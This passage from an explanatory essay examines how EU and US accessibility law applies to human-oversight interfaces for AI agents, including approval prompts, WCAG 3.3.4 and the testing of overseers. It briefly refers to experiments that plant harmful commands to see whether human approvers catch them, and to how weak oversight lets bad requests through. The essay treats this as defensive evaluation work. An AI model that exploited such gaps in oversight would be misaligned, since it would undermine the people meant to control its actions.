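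The argument against is that "in accordance with" brings in the limits of the two earlier laws as well as their requirements, and one of those laws, the European Accessibility Act, covers services for consumers. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's analysis, likewise says the requirements apply where a system already falls within EU accessibility law. On this reading, Article 16(l) would still make the AI system's provider responsible, whereas the earlier laws mainly bind the bank.

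The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail for a private bank, because a recital can help interpret an article but can't create a duty that isn't in the article. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Even on the narrower reading, public bodies have duties under the Web Accessibility Directive, which covers internal websites they have published or substantially revised since 23 September 2019. A benefits officer who oversees a system through a browser should therefore get an accessible dashboard. The directive doesn't cover a desktop program, or a mobile app meant only for staff.

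Enforcement of the accessibility duty in Article 16(l) may be weak wherever the duty applies. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to show that the system meets one section of the Act, which includes Article 14 on human oversight. Article 16(l) is in the next section, so a system could pass this assessment and carry the EU's CE mark even if its Approve button has no name for a screen reader to read out. Authorities could still fine the provider afterwards, but not under the Act's ban on exploiting disabled people's vulnerabilities, because inaccessible or badly designed interfaces don't count as exploitation, according to the European Disability Forum (2025).

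Article 14 might help indirectly. If the bank assigned a blind officer to oversight, a dashboard the officer couldn't read would arguably fail the requirement that the people assigned be able to monitor the system. But the bank could avoid the problem by assigning a sighted officer instead.

### Consumer agents and workplace tools

Most agents that people use at home aren't high-risk, so the European Accessibility Act matters more for these agents. It has applied to new services since 28 June 2025, though some older arrangements have until June 2030. The Act covers services including consumer banking and e-commerce. It defines e-commerce as services provided through websites or mobile services, at a consumer's request, with a view to making a consumer contract.

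A supermarket's own shopping agent fits this definition easily. A general-purpose agent fits less well, since it helps conclude contracts when it buys sparkling water but not when it sorts photographs. A coding agent in a terminal fits even less well. The law defines consumers as people acting outside their trade or profession, so it wouldn't protect the shop owner who wanted a photo gallery for the shop's website. It exempts service businesses with fewer than ten employees and low turnover, and any business can argue that a requirement would be a disproportionate burden.

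In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) prohibits discrimination by businesses open to the public, but federal regulations set no technical standard for their websites or apps. Courts also disagree about whether the ADA covers businesses that exist only online, as many makers of agents do. A blind customer's claim against an AI company may therefore be less certain than one against a supermarket chain.

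Government services have clearer rules. In 2024 the Justice Department required state and local governments to make their web content and mobile apps accessible. After a one-year postponement announced in 2026, those serving 50,000 or more people have until April 2027 and smaller ones until April 2028. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act covers technology that federal agencies buy or use, including tools for their own staff. The ADA requires private employers with at least 15 workers to accommodate individual employees with disabilities, but not to meet a web standard in advance.

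| Who answers the prompt | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A customer using a bank's payment agent | European Accessibility Act | ADA |
| A shopper using a general-purpose agent | European Accessibility Act, arguably | ADA, but courts disagree about online-only businesses |
| A loan officer at a private bank | AI Act oversight duties from December 2027, and employment law | ADA employment rules |
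| An official using a browser-based internal tool | Web Accessibility Directive | Section 508 if the official works for a federal agency |

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

WCAG, the web accessibility guidelines, has no legal force until a law adopts it. The Justice Department's rule adopts version 2.1 at Level AA, the middle of three levels. Section 508 still uses version 2.0, which lacks criterion 4.1.3 on announcing status messages. A federal agency's tool could therefore meet version 2.0 without announcing "Waiting for your approval" to a screen reader.

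The EU applies WCAG less directly, through the European standard EN 301 549, which incorporates WCAG 2.1 at Level AA. Public bodies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the Web Accessibility Directive. The European Accessibility Act sets general goals, and the European Union's *Accessibility requirements for services and products* lists enough time to complete tasks as one of them. Companies may choose how to meet these goals, but Hogan Lovells recommends testing against EN 301 549 and WCAG because regulators are likely to use them as benchmarks.

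### An agent's purchase under WCAG 3.3.4

WCAG's closest equivalent to a rule about approval prompts is success criterion 3.3.4, which is at Level AA. It covers web pages that create legal commitments or financial transactions, change or delete data that the user controls, or submit test answers. At least one of these must be true:

- the user can reverse the submission
- the page checks the user's data for input errors and lets the user correct them
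- the user can review, confirm and correct the information before the submission becomes final.

Suppose a blind man asks an agent to book a cheap flight "on the 12th". He means March, but the agent chooses a non-refundable fare in April. The airline's website shows a review page with the full date, and the agent presses "Confirm". The airline has met the criterion because its site offered a chance to review the booking, even though the man never learned about the page.

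The agent's own web interface probably has to meet the criterion too, since his request there leads to a payment. He can't reverse a non-refundable booking. The software could check his data for errors, but it would find none because "the 12th" is a valid day. The agent's developer might then claim to comply even though the man has bought the wrong ticket. The criterion is meant for users who fill in the form and make the mistakes themselves, but here the agent filled it in.

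Only a chance to review and correct the details would help him. The prompt would need to give the month, route and price, and say that he can't get a refund. A bare choice between "Approve" and "Deny" doesn't quite meet the criterion, which also calls for a way to correct the information. Changing April to March in the prompt would be much quicker for a switch user than refusing and typing the request again.

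Criterion 3.3.4 doesn't always require an agent to ask before acting. An agent that moves emails to a trash folder without asking can comply because the user can restore them. The criterion also doesn't require anyone to read the review page, so an interface can fully comply even when a person confirms fifty bookings without looking at them.

### Can a rule on oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks that rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and argued that they depend on abilities people mostly don't have. A policy may let a government use an algorithm that makes serious mistakes as long as a person checks the results. Research shows that people often can't tell which results are wrong, so the checks fail. But the policy still makes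 the algorithm look acceptable, and officials can blame the checker when something goes wrong.

Green wrote about algorithms that advise governments, before today's agents existed, but newer evidence supports part of his argument. For example, it would have been a bad mistake for a rule to treat approval by Anthropic's paid testers as a safeguard.

However, people's ability to oversee a system depends partly on its design. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the better prompts more than halved unsafe approvals. Green's claim about legitimacy is also harder to test, because it depends on what governments would have done without the policy. Some would have abandoned a faulty algorithm, but others might have used it with no checks.

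One reply to Green is that the law could require evidence that oversight works, and he largely agrees. He proposes that public agencies justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that their planned oversight is effective, and submit both for public approval. Testing the oversight alone would answer only part of his objection, because an agency may be wrong to automate benefits decisions even if an overseer reliably catches the system's errors.

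### What a test of oversight could look like

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist with items such as "there is a stop button" and "the overseer has had training". This is cheap, but it doesn't show whether the button and the training work. Researchers could instead have overseers monitor a system for a set time and measure how often they notice errors, and how often they intervene or override decisions when they should. This gives better evidence but costs more, and the result may not hold in another workplace or after a software update.

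Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Standards bodies were drafting relevant standards in 2025, including ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands shows that a company can test approvals directly, though a legal test would also need to count refusals of harmless requests.

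A standard would also need to require separate results for disabled overseers. Suppose it requires overseers to catch 80% of bad requests on average. If 90% of a company's overseers catch 88% and the remaining 10%, who use screen readers, catch only 20%, the average is 81.2% (0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 20). The company would pass even though its screen reader users miss 80% of bad requests with its interface.

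Short tests are also too unreliable for deciding who may do the job. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20 planted requests, someone who catches 80% in the long run will fail about 37% of the time by chance. The same test works well for finding serious problems, since someone who catches only half would pass less than 1% of the time.

### Competence rules and disabled workers

A requirement for competent overseers could lead employers to exclude disabled people. An employer might decide that someone with dyslexia reads too slowly, or that a blind employee can't be competent because of a fault in the software, such as a dashboard that doesn't work with a screen reader.

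Article 26 of the AI Act leaves a deployer's other legal obligations in place, including those under the EU's employment equality directive of 2000. The directive requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation, meaning changes that let a disabled person do the job, unless the burden would be disproportionate. It doesn't require them to employ someone who can't perform the essential functions of the job even with those changes. The "necessary support" mentioned in Article 26 could likewise include a compatible screen reader or more time.

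In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a blind woman who served as a juror in Bulgaria. A judge had kept her out of all his criminal hearings for more than a year. The court accepted that examining some evidence might require sight, but it ruled against excluding her completely without considering what she could do or what accommodation might help. Another 2021 case concerned an Estonian prison officer who lost his job because his hearing fell below a fixed minimum. The rules allowed officers to wear glasses for the eyesight test but not a hearing aid for the hearing test. The court rejected this absolute standard too.

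An employer should therefore test a blind overseer on the actual task, with their own screen reader, before deciding that they can't do it. The Americans with Disabilities Act leads to a similar result in the US. Employers can't use requirements that screen out disabled people unless these are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Employment tests must measure the relevant skill and not a sensory or manual impairment, unless the test is meant to measure sensory or manual skills. The law's examples of reasonable accommodation include modified equipment, changed schedules and qualified readers.

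Speed is harder to resolve. Suppose an overseer catches as many bad requests as anyone else but can make only 45 decisions an hour, and the employer expects 60. US employers generally don't have to lower a production standard they apply to everyone, although they may have to provide an accommodation that helps someone meet it. If the requests can wait until the afternoon, the employer could give the overseer fewer of them or more hours. If an agent controls machinery and the overseer must answer within 30 seconds, speed is probably essential to the job.

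Employers also can't easily fix software they bought, so they need to check its accessibility before signing the contract. If a bank buys a dashboard that no screen reader can read, its blind loan officers may need a colleague to read every case aloud. That could count as a reasonable accommodation, but it takes two people's time for each decision and brings back the risk that a helper leaves something out.
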